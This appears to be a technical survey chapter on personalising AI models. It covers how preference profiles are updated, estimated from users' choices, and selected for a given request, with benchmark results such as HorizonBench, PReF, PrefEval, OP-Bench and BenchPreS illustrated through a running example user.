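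Suppose Maya's profile says that she is vegetarian, with m = 1, and she starts asking for fish recipes. With a = 0.3, m falls to 0.7 after the first request and to 0.49 after the second. If the system drops an entry once m is below 0.5, two requests remove a preference that had held for years. With a = 0.1, removing it would take seven requests.

Updating a profile quickly is useful only if the signals are reliable. Maya may want a fish recipe, for example, only because her father is coming to dinner. If one signal in ten is misleading, two misleading signals will come in a row about once every 110 signals on average. With a = 0.3, each such pair overturns a correct entry. With a = 0.1, this happens very rarely, but if Maya asks about dinner once a week, she will get outdated suggestions for seven weeks after her tastes change.

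The threshold should also depend on how bad each mistake would be. Giving fish to a vegetarian is worse than giving lentils to someone who would also eat fish. If it is nine times as bad, and the system treats m as the probability that Maya is still vegetarian, it should switch only when m is below 0.1. With a = 0.3, that takes seven fish requests in a row instead of two, so asking her would be quicker.

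An average can also make a difference in context look like drift. Suppose Maya wants a short answer every morning and a long one every evening, and the system keeps a single average for length, where 1 means short and 0 means long. With a = 0.3, the average settles at 0.59 after each morning and 0.41 after each evening. The system therefore predicts short answers in the evening and long ones in the morning, and it is wrong every time.

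### Combining a fast and a slow average

Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, try to get both speed and stability. Their method, PAMU, mixes a plain average of the last few turns with an exponential moving average:

estimate = λ × recent average + (1 − λ) × m

PAMU keeps two averages for each of five features of style, including tone, length and formality, and turns the results into an instruction such as "Length: brief". If the two averages for a feature move far apart relative to their usual variation, PAMU treats the gap as a sign that the user's preference has changed.

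With a recent average over two turns, a = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, one contrary signal lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.70, and a second lowers it to 0.41. (Sun and colleagues use a coefficient β that weights the past, so a = 0.1 here is β = 0.9 in their notation.) The mixture therefore responds as quickly as a single average with a = 0.3. If both signals were accidents, they still distort the mixture's estimate, but it recovers faster. Two ordinary signals bring it back to 0.92, compared with only 0.75 for the single average.

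Sun and colleagues added PAMU to four existing memory systems and tested them on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the best system's score on questions about time rose from 17.6 to 23.2 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. But LoCoMo's questions are about facts, so the scores don't show whether the style of the answers suited users. Removing either of PAMU's averages also made the results slightly worse than those of the same memory system without PAMU, which is hard to explain if the scores reflect how well PAMU tracks preferences.

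Sun and colleagues wrote a five-turn dialogue as a more direct test. The user asks for jokes and then says, "I have a serious task now." Human raters scored how well the response fit at 4.5 out of 5 with PAMU and 2.2 without it. However, an assistant that followed only the latest message would also have become serious.

PAMU's signals have a problem too. PAMU estimates the preferred length from the length of the assistant's own recent responses. If the assistant has been writing six paragraphs at a time, PAMU treats that as evidence that Maya likes six-paragraph responses.

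### When the user never mentions the change

Moving averages need direct signals of a preference, and people don't always give them. Maya might mention that a blood test worried her doctor but never tell the assistant that she now eats fish. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out a new preference from an event like the blood test.

A program keeps a record of each simulated user's preferences and the links between them, such as the link from diet to choice of restaurant. Occasionally, a life event changes several linked preferences at once. Language models then write six months of conversations to match the record, averaging about 163,000 tokens per user. The user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, though some of these show in later conversations.

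Each of the 4,245 questions offers five responses that differ in which preference they suit. One suits the current preference and, if the preference has changed, another suits the old one.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, answering 52.8% of the questions correctly. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores could fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models had all got wrong without seeing the history.

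When the 25 models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly. This is weak evidence that the models find changed preferences especially difficult. The excess comes almost entirely from conversations written by OpenAI's o3, one of the three models that generated the data. In conversations written by the other two, the rates were 25.7% and 24.6%. The models also did badly on preferences that had never changed, scoring only 2.7 percentage points higher than on those that had.

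Li and colleagues provide better evidence from a smaller test of two newer models. They took 200 questions about changed preferences and gave the models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. The outdated preference accounted for 76 of GPT-6 Astra's 146 errors and 47 of Gemini's 84, more than half for each model. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models could often use a change when the user stated it, but they frequently failed to infer it from the conversations.

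People can usually infer the new preference from the conversation about the event. Three annotators read that conversation for each of 60 questions, and the majority picked the intended preference 87% of the time.

Li and colleagues also measured how often real preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated their preferences before and after events they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six preferences the participant had linked to the event had moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of two points, the figure was 46%. Some of those ratings might have changed without the event, and most participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so the rate may differ for other people.

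If large changes follow only about one event in six, an assistant shouldn't rewrite a profile whenever something happens in the user's life. The doctor's worry about Maya's blood test is a good reason to ask whether she has changed what she eats, but not enough reason to delete "vegetarian" from her profile.

### Keeping the conversations

Since every summary leaves something out, a system could skip the profile and give the model the user's old conversations. HorizonBench provides some support for this. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 27% to 21.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58% to 42%, when they wrote notes on the relevant conversations and answered from the notes. Their scores fell even though their instructions were to record any preference that changed.

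Searching the history for relevant passages didn't solve the problem either. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on changed preferences when given the full history, but 42.2% when given only the ten turns that best matched the question's keywords. The search found the conversation about the life event less often than random selection would have, since a conversation about a blood test, for example, shares few words with a question about dinner.

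POPI's results seem to show the opposite, since its summaries beat raw signals on average. But POPI's tests involved stable preferences, and its summariser was trained for the task, while the models in HorizonBench only followed instructions. The benefit of a summary also depended on the model using it. On ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 did better with the raw choices than with POPI's summary (79% against 71%), while the smallest model tested did far worse with them (27% against 63%). Stronger models may benefit less from a summary, although POPI's summaries beat raw signals with every model on a test about reviews.

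The main argument against relying on raw history is how much the model has to read. A history of 163,000 tokens is about 3,000 times as long as a typical POPI summary on ELIX, and the model would have to process it whenever Maya asked a question. She would also find it much harder to check than a page of text, and storing it exposes more of her life if someone else gets access.

A system can keep both the profile and the conversations, using the profile for everyday answers and checking the conversations when an entry is in doubt. If each entry is linked to the messages behind it, the system can trace "vegetarian" to something Maya said years ago and compare it with her recent requests, which include salmon. Once she confirms the change, the system can add "eats fish but not meat" and give the old entry an end date.

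Keeping old conversations also protects users when the summariser changes. When Anthropic moved people to Claude's new memory, it gave them until 9 September 2026 to export the old version in case the new one had lost something. They could then paste the export into a chat and point out what was missing. A better summariser with access to the original conversations could look for missing preferences without relying on the user, including any that the old memory had never recorded.

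## Numerical profiles estimated from a user's choices

Maya can say that she wants short answers on shift, but she would struggle to say how much friendliness she would give up to make an answer one paragraph shorter. A numerical profile can record that trade-off because the system estimates the profile from her choices.

### A user as a list of weights

The usual model describes each response by a few features and gives each user a weight on each feature:

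r_u(x, y) = w_u · f(x, y)

Here f(x, y) lists the features of response y to request x, and w_u lists user u's weights. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the user chooses one over the other.

Suppose the features are brevity and warmth, and Maya's weights are (2, −0.5). One response is one unit briefer and one unit less warm than the other. The reward gap is 2 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 2.5, so the model predicts that she will choose the briefer response with probability sigmoid(2.5), or about 92%. For a user with weights (−1, 1), the gap is −2 and the probability of choosing the briefer response is 12%.

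The weights also determine how much of one trait offsets another. For Maya, one unit of brevity offsets four units of warmth, so a response that is one unit briefer but four units warmer than its rival would have an even chance of being chosen.

Once the features are fixed, finding the weights is an ordinary logistic regression. Each choice moves the weights towards the features of the chosen response and away from those of the rejected one, and moves them further when the choice was unexpected.

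### Learning the features from many users

Features that developers define by hand might miss what people care about. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that learns the features from other people's choices. These choices form a partly filled table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. If tastes vary in only a few ways, a small set of features and weights can reproduce the filled cells and predict the empty ones.

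PReF trains a neural network to compute the features of any response, so it works even on responses that nobody has rated. Fitting the features and weights together is unstable because the best value of each depends on the other, so PReF starts from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table. It then adjusts the features and weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights. In one test with 40 answers per user, adding features beyond the sixth improved results only a little.

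Low-rank reward modelling, which Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LoRe*, has the same structure, but its weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. It therefore needs a separate feature for coldness to represent a user who dislikes warmth. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this limitation with simulated users who had opposing tastes. With a single feature, LoRe correctly predicted 51% of choices, about the same as guessing, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. With a second feature, LoRe also predicted 89%.

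Both methods depend on whose choices they learn from. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. If the number of raters is fixed, collecting more comparisons from each cannot bring the bound to zero, because those raters may not resemble everyone else. For a given number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater. But one comparison per rater would not show which tastes occur together in the same person, so developers still need several from each.

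### Choosing the next comparison

Some comparisons reveal much more than others. PReF looks for the pair of responses whose reward gap it is least sure about. If d is the difference between the two responses' features, the uncertainty is proportional to

√(d · H⁻¹d), where H = cI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The sum is over the user's earlier comparisons, and p is the predicted probability of a choice in each. The constant c comes from the penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. H therefore adds up what the system has learned about each feature.

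Suppose Maya has judged ten pairs that differed only by one unit of brevity, and p was close to 50% each time. Each pair adds 0.25 to the brevity entry, whereas a choice the system could already predict with 92% confidence would have added only 0.07. With c = 1, the brevity entry is now 3.5, while the warmth entry is still 1. The uncertainty is 0.53 for another pair one unit apart in brevity and 1 for a pair one unit apart in warmth, so the next question should be about warmth.

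PReF then has a language model write two responses that differ in the required way. With simulated users, 15 answers to such pairs were as useful as more than 40 answers to random pairs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a related idea to robots, aiming questions at features that the earlier data left undetermined.

However, a question about a single feature can ask for a preference the person doesn't have. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking such questions, but gives the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness or colour. Similarly, Maya may have no opinion about warmth until she sees it in a particular answer.

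### How well the weights predict real choices

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned a volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteer compared GPT-4o's default response with a version adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, especially since the features came from simulated users. But the test had no version adapted to the average volunteer, so some of the improvement may have come from changes that most people would like.

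LoRe's published results looked even better. On the PRISM ratings, it predicted 71% of new users' choices from fewer than four examples per user, compared with 61% for a single model used for everyone. Eldagla and colleagues then found a bug in the released code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so only the rejected ones had brackets and quotation marks, and a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. When they corrected this, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Their correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had affected the published figures.

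In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reran the main methods with a different base model. On PRISM, LoRe scored 60.0%, a model without personalisation 60.1%, and their own method, VRF, 61.8%. VRF's lead was much larger on PersonalLLM, at 95.3% against 90.4% in the version with the most diverse users. However, PersonalLLM simulates its users as weighted combinations of ten reward models, so the linear assumption is true of them by construction.

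Eldagla and colleagues tested that assumption directly by splitting each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is shared by everyone and δ_u is the user's departure from it. The model was fitted to the choices of 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The shared part raised accuracy by about three percentage points over the pretrained reward model. Setting every δ_u to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Personal weights also showed no benefit for people with more than 250 comparisons or for the users in PRISM. Chen, Zheng and Zhu had also found that modelling personal tastes barely improved predictions on PRISM.

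The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues gave two groups of users in the PRISM data opposite artificial preferences, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The real users may have had weaker tastes, or tastes that the frozen base model's features didn't capture. The volunteers' results could also differ because PReF can generate responses that vary strongly along its features, whereas PRISM's participants rated whatever the chatbots wrote. If so, comparisons designed to elicit preferences can reveal some that ordinary ratings don't.

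### Inferring a hidden variable

Variational preference learning, or VPL, drops the requirement that rewards be weighted sums. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. A network called an encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that stands for whatever is different about this user. The reward model then takes z as an extra input. Training maximises

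expected ln P(choices | z) − β × KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards a z that helps predict the user's choices. The second is a Kullback-Leibler penalty that keeps the encoder's distribution q close to p, a standard bell curve that is the same for everyone. The encoder can estimate z for a new user without further training.

A user's choices can be used to estimate the gaps between rewards but not their absolute level, and the learned rewards can have very different ranges for different users. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that response to others in the data, which puts all users' rewards on the same scale from 0 to 1.

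Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on a dataset with two types of simulated user, one that always preferred the more helpful response and one that always preferred the more honest one. They removed the pairs of responses on which the two types agreed. VPL predicted 75% of choices correctly, while a single reward model predicted 50%. In simulated robot tasks, choosing informative questions halved the number of questions VPL needed.

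*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) identifies a weakness in VPL. The penalty disappears if the encoder gives every user the same distribution. If the reward model can predict choices almost as well without z, training may settle on that solution, called posterior collapse. The system still produces a profile for each user, but it contains no information. With four types of simulated user, VPL collapsed at every value of β that Kim and Kim tried, scoring 57.0%, against 57.1% for a model with no profile.

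They fixed this by creating an artificial opposite of each user, with every choice reversed. Training pushes the average of z to change sign for the opposite while its spread stays the same, so z has to depend on the choices. Accuracy rose to 61.6%. Reversing the choices is also an easy way to test any system of this kind. If Maya's profile hardly changes when all her choices are reversed, it doesn't reflect her preferences.

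Lee and colleagues' VRF keeps the weighted sum but stores each user as a distribution, as VPL does. It gives more weight to the user's answers that provide more certain estimates. If one answer gives an estimate of 2 with variance 1 and another gives 0 with variance 4, the combined estimate is 1.6 with variance 0.8. On PRISM, VRF was only slightly more accurate than a shared model, but its probabilities were much more reliable, with 68% less calibration error. When its estimate of Maya's tastes is uncertain, a system can ask her a question or fall back on a standard answer.

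### A user with no history

A new user has made no choices, so the system has to start from other people's, most simply from the population average, w̄. PReF penalises the weights towards zero, so before a user answers anything, it predicts 50% for every pair. Eldagla and colleagues instead pull δ_u towards zero, so a new user begins with the tastes people share, such as a liking for clear writing.

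The average weights were hard to improve on in tests. For 60 new users, they predicted 66.6% of choices. Learning from five of the user's own answers lowered this to 65.4%, because the system fitted noise, and with 50 answers it was still only 66.1%.

The average predicts an individual's preferences poorly when people divide into groups, such as those who prefer short answers and those who prefer long ones. A system can instead start from similar users. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) treats a new user as a mixture of earlier users and updates the mixture by Bayes' rule. Suppose the mixture starts with two earlier users at 50% each, and the first would choose a brief response 90% of the time and the second 20%. If Maya chooses the brief response, the first user's share rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%.

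*Premier* (2026) does something similar for image generation. It describes a new user as a combination of existing ones and learns only the proportions, which reduces overfitting when the user has supplied few examples. *P-GenRM* (2026) starts from prototypes that represent groups of users. As with Grundy's stereotypes, someone with unusual tastes may be assigned other people's preferences until they have given enough answers to correct the profile.

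### Where the weights go wrong

Using a single set of weights means assuming that a person wants the same things everywhere. Suppose Maya's weight on brevity is 2 at work and −2 when she studies, and 70% of her comparisons come from work. For pairs one unit apart in brevity, the best single weight is 0.63. It predicts that she will choose the briefer response 65% of the time in both settings, but she actually chooses it 88% of the time at work and 12% of the time when she studies.

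The system could keep separate weights for each context, but it would then have to estimate each set from fewer answers. Features can also depend on the request, so a model could learn a feature for brevity in urgent questions. That would help only if the request revealed the context, and a question about a drug's side effects may look the same whether she asks it on the ward or at her desk. Lee and colleagues leave both context and preference drift to future work.

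The features may also leave out what matters to the user. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robotics paper, points out that the choice of features limits which preferences a system can learn. If every feature is about style, no set of weights can represent the fact that Maya is vegetarian. If she rejects a chicken recipe that also happens to be long, the system will count this as a preference for brevity.

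Adding a feature for meat helps, but a weighted sum still treats her diet as something she would trade for other qualities, such as brevity. With a weight of −5 on meat and 2 on brevity, a chicken recipe that is three units briefer than a lentil one scores 6 − 5 = 1 point higher, so the model predicts that she will choose the chicken 73% of the time. A dietary rule should instead limit which responses the system considers.

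Sometimes several sets of weights explain the same choices. Suppose every brief response Maya sees is also less warm by the same amount. Her choices then reveal only the difference between her weights for brevity and warmth, which is 2.5. Weights of (2, −0.5), (1.25, −1.25) and (0, −2.5) all fit equally well, though the last describes someone who doesn't care about length. If one response is one unit briefer and one unit warmer than the other, the three sets give probabilities of 82%, 50% and 8% that she chooses it. A penalty on large weights would select the middle set, which is wrong here. One comparison between equally long responses that differ in warmth would start to distinguish the three sets.

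Another ambiguity remains however many comparisons she makes. The system could replace brevity and warmth with their sum and difference and change her weights to (0.75, 1.25), and every prediction would stay the same. Shenfeld and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both note this ambiguity. Because of it, a single learned weight has no fixed meaning.

### Compared with a written profile

A written profile can start from one sentence, such as "three sentences when I'm on shift", while a numerical profile requires choices from many other people to learn the features, and then a series of answers from the user. But a numerical profile can capture tastes that the user never puts into words.

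Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF, which estimates a numerical profile from a user's choices, with the instructions that participants in the PRISM dataset had written for a chatbot. Responses that followed the written instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses beat them 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. But language models both simulated the users' choices and judged the results, so PReF learned from the same kind of source that later assessed it. A trained summariser might also have produced better instructions than the participants did.

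Maya can understand "prefers short answers at work" but not a weight of 0.75 on the third feature. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label each of PReF's features based on the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", matched attributes the researchers had used to create the simulated users. These labels could help a user check a profile, but they are guesses about what each feature measures. Features that developers define by hand are easier to understand.

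Maya could correct a written profile with one edit, but to correct numerical weights she would need either a slider for each feature or a series of choices that contradict her earlier ones. If she has chosen the shorter of two responses 20 times and the system counts all choices equally, she will have to choose the longer one in 20 similar pairs to bring her weight on brevity back to zero.

Text profiles can also be reused easily with different models, as POPI's summaries were. Weights can be reused too, as long as the network that computes the features stays the same. PReF's feature network was a small model that scored responses written by much larger ones, so a company could replace the model that writes Maya's answers and keep her weights. If the company retrained the feature network, her old weights would be meaningless, and it would have to estimate new ones from her stored choices.

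## Deciding which stored preferences apply to a request

After a few months, Maya's profile might hold a hundred entries. Most of her requests need one or two of them, and many need none. Before it writes an answer, the assistant has to choose:

1. It retrieves the entries that might matter.
2. It judges whether each one applies, given what the answer is for and who will read it.
3. It checks them against the request itself. If Maya asks for a full explanation during a shift, her request overrides "short answers at work".
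4. It uses each remaining entry, ignores it, or asks her about it.

An assistant can err by ignoring a preference that the user expected it to remember. It can also err by using a preference where it is irrelevant or inappropriate, which is called over-personalisation.

### Searching the profile

A common way to find candidate entries is similarity search. An embedding model turns the request and each entry into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The system then ranks the entries by cosine similarity:

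similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product of the two vectors, and |a| is the length of a. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans. A good answer would leave out the jazz clubs, but the two messages have almost no words in common. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for travel and one for music. The request might be (3, 1), "prefers window seats" (1, 0) and "dislikes jazz" (0, 1). The request's cosine similarity is 0.95 with the window seat entry and 0.32 with the jazz entry, so a system that keeps entries above 0.5 would miss the jazz preference and retrieve one that doesn't help answer the question.

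Real vectors have hundreds of numbers and capture some of the association between New Orleans and jazz. But similarity search compares each stored preference with the question, and the dislike of jazz matters because of what the answer is likely to contain. An assistant can get round this by drafting an answer first and searching the profile with the draft, which would mention jazz clubs.

Another approach is to skip the search and put the whole profile in the prompt. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could list a user's preferences from profiles of about 152 entries each. Every model found all of them. With profiles of that size, the hard part is deciding which preferences to use.

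### Preferences the assistant fails to use

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, PrefEval, measures how often models ignore a preference they should follow. It has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, across 20 topics such as restaurants and fitness. A generic answer to the question would probably violate the preference. Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 pairs in all: the user states it outright, reveals it by choosing among options, or mentions it in passing. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.

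In the original results, Claude 3 Sonnet followed a preference stated outright 80% of the time in the shortest conversations. This fell to 13% after ten turns of other conversation and 8% after 300 turns. Adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences raised these last two figures to 99% and 55%. So in longer conversations the model could often retrieve the preference, but rarely used it without a reminder.

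For most models, the best method was to retrieve the five past exchanges most similar to the question. Even a weak match, such as the dislike of jazz, could rank near the top because the inserted conversations were on random topics. In a profile full of travel preferences, more exchanges could rank above it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested some newer models on questions about restaurants. Without a reminder, GPT-4.1 scored 50% after ten turns and o3 scored 71%, but after 300 turns they scored 11% and 5%. A reminder raised the scores after 300 turns to 70% and 43%.

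The closest evidence for current models comes from *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which gave models a list of 16 stored memories and scored how far each answer relied on a particular preference, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (explicitly). When the preference suited the situation, GPT-6 Astra averaged 78 and GLM-5.3 averaged 88, compared with 11 and 16 without the memories. These scores can't be compared directly with PrefEval's, because the preference was in a short list rather than a long conversation. They do suggest that current models usually use a relevant preference when it is given to them directly.

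Every question in PrefEval calls for the stored preference, so an assistant could get a perfect score by applying everything it knew to every request. Such an assistant would be very annoying to use because it would apply preferences to requests where they are irrelevant.

### Preferences that appear where they don't belong

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for over-personalisation with 1,700 questions based on long dialogues involving 20 people. Of these, 418 test whether the assistant brings up personal details irrelevant to the question, and 882 test whether it keeps returning to the same details across different questions. The other 400 concern excessive agreement, which a later section covers.

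Six models were tested without memory and with each of four memory systems. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system.

The fall from 99.9 to 38.0 is striking, even though some decline was inevitable because an assistant that knows nothing about a user can't bring up personal details. The repetition scores are harder to interpret because they measure how similar an assistant's answers are to one another, and answers that suit one person's tastes should be somewhat similar.

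Hu and colleagues traced the problem partly to retrieval. The memory systems returned entries even when nothing in the profile was relevant. A stricter similarity threshold would remove many of these, but it wouldn't help with questions that only look related to the user's interests, because the entries MemU retrieved for those had an average similarity of about 80% to the question. The models' attention, their internal weighting of different parts of the input, was also more than twice as high for each token of memory as for each token of the question.

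Some of the remedies tested raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20% but often lowered scores on LoCoMo, which tests memory for long conversations, by as much as 8.5%. Others left LoCoMo scores stable but raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%.

A preference can also deserve some weight without deciding the whole answer. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built a benchmark called RPEval around this distinction. For each pair of a preference and a request, the correct treatment is one of three:

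- **Ignore:** answer as if the preference didn't exist.
- **Support:** include suggestions based on the preference alongside general ones.
- **Dominate:** let the preference determine the answer.

In one example, a parent who eats a high-protein diet asks for vegetable dishes for a child who has started to like vegetables. The assistant should ignore the parent's diet, but GPT-4.1 suggested chicken rolls, a beef salad and a stir-fry with shrimp.

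When the preference should have been ignored, people chose to ignore it 86% of the time. The four models tested did so between 6% and 38% of the time, although they were instructed to decide whether the preference was useful. Sorting all the pairs by the similarity between the preference and the request gave the right treatment 36% of the time, about as often as guessing among three options would.

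Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but their results are mixed and four models are too few to establish a trend. In written answers, the small model Qwen2.5-7B ignored irrelevant preferences in 46% of cases, while the three larger models did so in 2% to 7%. When the models only had to name the correct treatment, the small one did worst.

### Messages to other people

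Suppose Maya's profile says she likes blunt answers, and she asks the assistant to write to a patient's family about a delayed discharge. She wants the assistant to be blunt with her, but she almost certainly doesn't want to send the family a blunt letter.

BenchPreS tests cases like this. Yoon and colleagues combined ten invented user profiles with 39 writing tasks, each with a formal recipient, such as a letter to a bank applying for a loan. Every profile included five preferences about role, style, tone, expressions such as emojis, and nickname. On average, 1.7 of the five suited a given task and 3.3 didn't. Two rates summarise the results:

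misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences

An assistant that applied every stored preference would have a misapplication rate and an appropriate application rate of 100%. Gemini 3 Pro came close, with 86% and 89%, and applied nearly three unsuitable preferences in an average letter. GPT-5.2 did best overall, with 41% and 87%. In one failure, a model titled a loan application "Turning a Plot Twist into a Comeback". Letting models reason before they answered raised both rates.

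Yoon and colleagues then added an instruction to apply preferences only where they suited the task:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied, before and after | Suitable preferences applied, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% → 12.8% | 88.7% → 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% → 40.7% | 87.6% → 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% → 14.0% | 87.9% → 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% → 21.5% | 87.3% → 86.6% |

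The researchers rightly stress that the instruction doesn't solve the problem, but it helped two of the models a great deal and had little downside. The cases were also easy, because the researchers kept only preferences whose suitability all three annotators agreed on. They left out situations where people might reasonably disagree, such as a negotiation with a former partner.

### The same request in a different situation

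When a user asks for a letter to a bank, the recipient is obvious from the request, but the clue to whether a stored preference applies is often much less prominent. PairPref consists of 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the stored preference and the wording of the request are the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation, so a model can't do well by always using preferences or by never using them.

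Lu and colleagues tested eight models from 2026. When given four replies to choose from, the models picked suitable ones for both situations in a pair 24% to 66% of the time. When they wrote their own answers, they got both right in only 4% to 18% of pairs. In 71% to 92% of pairs, they used the preference in both situations.

In the second situation of one pair, the user is at a market and wants to know which coffee to get. They normally insist on single-origin coffee poured by hand, but their remaining credit will cover only the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when it was one of four options, but when writing its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. Lu and colleagues count that answer as a failure, though a real coffee enthusiast might have welcomed the advice.

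Filtering entries by topic can't fix this, because coffee is equally relevant in both situations. A relevance filter accepted the preference both times in 98.6% of pairs. Stricter instructions helped less than they had with formal letters. They raised the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra got both written answers right from 18% to 27%.

The scores leave out answers that covered both possibilities, such as one dish if the user is eating alone and another if they have company. That makes the scoring cleaner, but such an answer is often a sensible way to handle doubt because it gives the user the choice without making them answer a question first.

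The tests so far all rely on someone other than the user to judge when a preference applies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead reports a study in which 87 users compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with some of the user's memories and one without. With ordinary instructions, users preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time, the one without it 41.9% of the time, and neither otherwise. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, users preferred the answer with memory 34.6% of the time and the one without it 49.3% of the time. When the instructions restricted memories to cases where they would clearly improve the answer, the figures were 43.3% and 40.6%.

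The researchers had selected questions where memory made a large difference to the answer, so these rates don't describe everyday use. With ordinary instructions, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48% to 37%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it (60% to 31%). Where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while an LLM judge chose it 67% of the time. A developer who relied on that judge would probably make an assistant more personal than its users want.

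### Working out what the user meant

Feng and colleagues propose a remedy called RP-Reasoner. It treats the choice as a question about what the user most likely means, given the request and the memory. By Bayes' rule:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The second-to-last factor is how likely a person with a given intent is to word the request this way. The last factor is how likely someone with these preferences is to have that intent, judged before the request arrives.

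Maya likes bluntness, so suppose the assistant starts with a 60% chance that she wants her letter to the family to be blunt and a 40% chance that she wants it to be gentle. A blunt letter would be an odd thing to send, so she would probably ask for one explicitly. Say there is a 20% chance that she would leave the tone unmentioned if she wanted a blunt letter, and a 90% chance if she wanted a gentle one. Since she didn't mention the tone, the probability that she wants a blunt letter falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.36), or 25%. When she asks how the kidneys regulate potassium, she would word the question the same way whether or not she wanted a blunt answer, so the estimate stays at 60%.

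RP-Reasoner has a language model rank the possible intents on each factor instead of calculating these probabilities. It then adds the ranks and picks the intent with the lowest total. Ranking discards the size of the differences between intents. In Maya's case, the gentle letter ranks first on wording and second on prior likelihood, while the blunt letter ranks the other way round. The totals are equal, and RP-Reasoner breaks ties at random, so the family would have an even chance of getting the blunt letter.

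It still worked well in tests with one preference at a time. The figures below show how often written answers treated the preference correctly, without and with RP-Reasoner:

| Model | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% → 72% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% → 70% | 100% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2% → 72% | 100% → 94% | 96% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% → 78% | 94% → 78% | 60% → 62% |

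The larger models over-personalised less and wrongly ignored almost no additional preferences. The small model became somewhat worse at handling preferences that deserved partial weight.

Profiles with several preferences were much harder. When all the preferences were irrelevant, GPT-5 with RP-Reasoner handled them all correctly in 55% of cases, up from 0%. When the profile mixed relevant and irrelevant preferences, as a real one would, the figure rose only from 1% to 4%. RP-Reasoner seems to be good at recognising that a request has nothing to do with the profile, but much worse at picking out the one entry that matters.

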